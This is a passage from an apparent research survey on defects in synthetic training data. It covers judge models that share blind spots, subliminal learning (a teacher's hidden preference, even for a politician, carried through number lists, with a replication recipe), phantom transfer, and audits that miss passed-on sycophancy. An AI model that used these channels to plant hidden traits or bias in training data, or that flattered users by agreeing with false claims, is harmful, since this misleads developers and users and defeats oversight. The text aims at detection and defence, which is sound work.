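The rise in MMLU score overstates the benefit of the synthetic text, because 300 billion more tokens of any kind would probably have helped. In a separate experiment that gives a fairer comparison, the score after 40 billion tokens was 45.0 with 2% synthetic text and 40.9 with none. The gain was therefore 6.9 points with synthetic text and 2.8 points without it.

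The evidence of harm is weaker. Chen and colleagues didn't chat-tune a model that had received the same extra training without synthetic text, so the extra training itself may have caused some of the drop on FollowBench. They also report no margins of error. If the test had 800 instructions, for example, a difference of 3.6 points would be only about 1.6 standard errors. The drop of 0.06 on MT-Bench is negligible for a test with 80 questions. In a second experiment, with synthetic solutions to mathematics problems, the stricter FollowBench score also fell, from 27.3 to 25.1, but that experiment lacked the same control.

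The unlearning result is the best sign that the synthetic text caused the damage. Chen and colleagues trained the model to give lower probabilities to the synthetic texts while keeping its predictions on other texts roughly the same. Unlearning on one billion tokens of synthetic text returned the FollowBench score to its original level, which training on 300 billion tokens of ordinary text had failed to do. But the MT-Bench score rose well above its original level, so unlearning did more than repair damage. It also lowered the model's score on grade-school mathematics, measured before chat tuning, from 16.6 to 11.5.

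Chen and colleagues also measured the model's perplexity on two chat datasets. After the model was trained on synthetic text, its perplexities shifted and varied less, which the researchers interpreted as overfitting. But both datasets consist largely of model-written text, so a model that had only become better at predicting such text might give the same result.

Later work makes part of this explanation more plausible. Li, Li and colleagues found a benefit from more varied tokens in responses, which fits the idea that repeated wording does harm, although they studied instruction tuning and not pretraining. However, SYNTH's builders have since trained models from scratch only on synthetic text, so they evidently don't consider a 2% share dangerous in itself.

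Counting tokens takes little compute and covers the whole dataset, but it produces many false alarms. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a 1% significance threshold, about 1,000 tokens would seem to differ by chance. Ranking tokens by the size of the difference helps. Counts of single tokens also miss habits that have no fixed wording, such as giving exactly three examples or ending every answer with an offer of more help. Researchers can also count list items, opening phrases, lengths and sentence patterns. To learn whether a difference matters, they have to vary it and train a model on the resulting data.

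### Mistakes that the judge shares

A judge model can remove only the faults it recognises. Xu and colleagues used the smaller Llama 3 model to rate the quality of Magpie's instructions, which Llama 3 models had written. For part of the data, the same model wrote and rated the instructions. Suppose Llama 3 had learned the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. It might then write the request "Explain why the Great Wall is visible from the Moon", and the rater would probably rate it as clear and interesting. The high rating would show that the request was consistent with what Llama 3 had learned, which was already likely because Llama 3 had written it.

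Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 responses are wrong. The judge would make the same mistake in 500 of these cases, so it never flags them. If it catches 80% of the other 500, it removes 400 wrong responses and leaves 600.

| Second judge | Faulty responses left |
| --- | --- |
| None | 600 |
| One with the same blind spots, which catches 80% of the other faults | 520 |
| One with different blind spots, which catches 80% of all the remaining faults | 120 |

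Agreement between two judges from the same family would be falsely reassuring here, because 500 of the 520 remaining faults would be mistakes that both judges share. Planted faults could also mislead if a researcher planted only mistakes that the first judge can detect, since its catch rate would appear to be 80% instead of the true 40%. The remaining faults may also be the most harmful, because a myth tends to be repeated in the same form, whereas random slips vary.

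Judges from different developers can share faults. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) added superficial cues to pairs of answers, such as an answer's source or date. Judges from several developers changed their verdicts, often without mentioning the cue in their explanations. The shifts were larger for creative writing than for factual questions. Removing such cues is easy, but judges may share other weaknesses that nobody has thought to test for.

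A judge can also introduce a defect. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) reports that a biased judge could shift a student model's behaviour just by choosing one answer from each pair. Every answer in such a dataset could be acceptable, and the bias would lie only in the judge's choices.

Fact checking avoids the shared mistakes if the reference comes from outside both models, such as an official table of doses or the result of running code. It has to include answers the judge accepted, because shared mistakes don't cause disagreements that would reveal them. It is slow, references can be wrong, and there is nothing to look up for a poem or advice about a difficult colleague.

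### Traits that the text doesn't mention

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues discovered that a model could pass on a liking for an animal through lists of numbers, which they called subliminal learning. A replication by van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, reused their code and followed the same steps:

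1. Tell a teacher model that it loves owls, for example, and thinks about them all the time.
2. Ask it to continue short sequences of numbers, and collect 30,000 replies.
3. Discard any reply that isn't a correctly formatted list of numbers, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. Train a student on these replies, starting from the same model as the teacher but without the instruction about owls.
5. Train a control student on numbers from the same model when nobody had told it to love anything.
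6. Ask both students to name their favourite animal.

Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the effect for several animals and also found it for actors and politicians. In the most striking case, they trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on numbers from a teacher model that favoured Donald Trump. The student then named Trump as its favourite politician about 78% of the time, compared with 0.06% for the control student. Sequences of chess moves also passed on preferences, though generally less strongly.

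However, the effect is unreliable. Students trained on numbers from teachers with a preference for elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. Google's Gemma 3 showed a smaller effect than Qwen, and Mistral's Ministral showed almost none. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer in only one of four models when a prompt gave the teacher its preference. Transfer also failed for more complex ideas, such as "AI is superior to humans".

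### Why the numbers carry a preference

Part of the explanation is that the teacher and student start from the same model. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, gives a compact form of the argument. Suppose fine-tuning gave the teacher its trait by changing the shared parameters by $\Delta$. Let $J$ be the matrix that describes how a small change in the parameters alters the model's outputs on the number prompts. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. If the student reduces the squared difference by gradient descent, its first step is proportional to $J^\top J \Delta$, and

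$$\Delta \cdot (J^\top J \Delta) = \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at worst sideways, whatever the prompts are about.

A model with only two parameters, $u$ and $v$, shows why the shared start matters. Suppose $v$ controls how much the model likes cats, and its answer to a number prompt is $u + 0.5v$. Both parameters start at 0. The teacher has learned to like cats, so its $v$ is 1 and it answers 0.5. A student trained by gradient descent to give the same answer ends up with $u = 0.4$ and $v = 0.2$. It matches the teacher's number exactly and picks up a fifth of the teacher's liking for cats. A different student, whose answer is $u - 0.5v$, would end up with $v = -0.2$ after the same training, so it would like cats less than before.

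Experiments mostly support the view that a shared base model matters. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) trained a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher based on OLMo, a model from another developer. After training on numbers from a teacher that favored cats, the student named cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before training. The rates for dogs and tigers also fell.

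The condition isn't absolute, though. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of trials with small models and counted how often a student gave the target animal a higher probability than every control student did.

| Teacher and student | Trials in which the student beat every control | Median rise in those trials, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
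| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between different models was real but usually weak. In Pythia models, the strongest cases often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. Using a teacher from a different model family should reduce the risk but not remove it. The risk is higher for companies that use their own chat model to write training data for another version of the same base model.

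### Why reading and embedding miss it

A reader can't find the trait in the data, because a list such as "654, 823, 571" has no meaning related to owls. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues also failed to identify the trait when they used judge models or showed a model many of the examples in its prompt.

Hadley and Gultepe argue that the link between the animal and the numbers comes from accidental connections in the model's weights. To test this, they added random noise to the weights and used the same noisy model as both teacher and student. The transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama, whereas the noise should have weakened a link that depended on meaningful associations, such as cats having nine lives. They tried only one version of the experiment, so the result is only suggestive.

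If they are right, an encoder has little chance of finding the trait, because its weights have different accidental connections and it was trained to group texts that belong together. Hadley and Gultepe found little sign of the trait even in the student's original model. They averaged its internal activations over 512 trait examples and 512 control examples, and the difference between the averages bore no relation to the animal.

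The numbers must differ somehow, or the student couldn't learn anything from them. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the numbers of a teacher that prefers pandas from control numbers, and its AUC was 0.53, barely better than guessing. Tang and colleagues drew numbers at random, matching only how often the teacher used each one, and these still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. Comparing number frequencies with those from an unbiased copy of the teacher could therefore show that some of these datasets were different, but not that the difference had anything to do with animals.

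In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report a partial exception. They averaged an untrained model's internal states over a biased dataset, added the average back while the model answered questions, and checked whether its preferences changed. Keyword searches and GPT-4o had found nothing in the data.

| Target | Before training | Predicted | After training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
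| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method got the direction right for three of the four targets, though it badly underestimated the change for Reagan. Wang and colleagues tried a range of strengths for the added average and reported the best result. A developer who didn't already know the answer couldn't tell which strength was best. They also point out that a mixture of biased and ordinary examples would be harder to check.

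Ordinary instruction data can carry preferences too. In a variant called phantom transfer, a teacher model with a preference, such as a liking for the UK, answers everyday requests, and researchers remove every answer that seems to hint at it. Student models still acquire the preference, sometimes even when they come from a different model family. According to *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), follow-up work found that the remaining answers contained subtle traces of the preference, which people and judge models could often identify. Careful reading is therefore more likely to help with written answers than with numbers. Someone could also contaminate a dataset deliberately, which is a good reason to record where training data came from.

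### Testing the trained model

The most direct check is to train one student on the data and another on comparable data from a different source, then compare their behaviour. The result can depend on how the students are trained. Feng and colleagues trained students on the same 25,800 number sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats. After ordinary fine-tuning, which can change every weight, the student named cats 3% of the time. With a rank-1 adapter, a small add-on that restricts how the weights can change, the figure was 87%. Feng and colleagues suggest that a restricted student can't easily memorise the sequences, so training makes a simpler change that fits them all, such as adding a preference for cats.

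Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, had concluded that the effect occurs only with LoRA adapters and is strongest at intermediate ranks. Feng and colleagues found that the peak at intermediate ranks came from using the same learning rate for every rank. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank, the lowest ranks showed the strongest transfer. Ordinary fine-tuning also transferred the preference once they used 500,000 examples. Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that produced the most transfer, so 87% is closer to a worst case than to a typical result. Even so, data that passes a test with one training recipe may still transfer the preference with another.

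The system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of each conversation) and the type of question also affect whether a test finds a defect. Nief and colleagues trained one student on numbers generated by a model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. The student named wolves 97.9% of the time under that prompt, but only 0.9% of the time under Qwen's usual prompt. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word, yet brought up the target animal in answers to everyday questions. Testers should therefore test with the training system prompt as well as others, and include open-ended requests such as "Tell me a short story".

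The hardest part is knowing what to look for. A tester who asks about animals won't discover a political bias. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, propose a method that doesn't require a guess. They have one teacher generate several datasets for different tasks, and they fine-tune a copy of the same base model on each. A trait should change the weights in much the same way every time, while the skills needed for each task vary. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average change in the weights and $S$ is the covariance matrix of the changes, their estimate of the trait's direction is

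$$\hat{u} = \frac{S^{-1}\bar\Delta}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar\Delta \rVert}.$$

Suppose three datasets move the weights by 1.1, 1.1 and 0.8 in the trait's direction, and by 10, 2 and 6 in the direction of some skill. The averages are 1 and 6, so the average change mostly reflects the skill. The variances are 0.02 and 10.7, and the two sets of changes are uncorrelated, so the formula divides each average by its variance, which gives an estimated direction of 50 for the trait and about 0.6 for the skill. The researchers can exaggerate the change in the estimated direction and read what the model writes. In their tests, the model began to mention the hidden animal in answers to unrelated questions.

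This is promising, but the tests covered only animal preferences, and the method needs several datasets from one teacher and a training run for each. It also returns a direction even when there is no trait. A harmless habit that appears in every dataset, such as using short sentences, could be just as consistent.

Less intensive scans of a trained model can detect only some kinds of trait. Madl's tool looks for words that have become unusually probable, which can expose a preference for a particular company or person, but it can't reliably detect behaviour that depends on the situation. Madl trained student models on the outputs of a teacher model that tended to agree with users' false claims, after masking the words that signalled agreement or correction. The students acquired about 63% of the teacher's tendency, and four audits failed to detect it.
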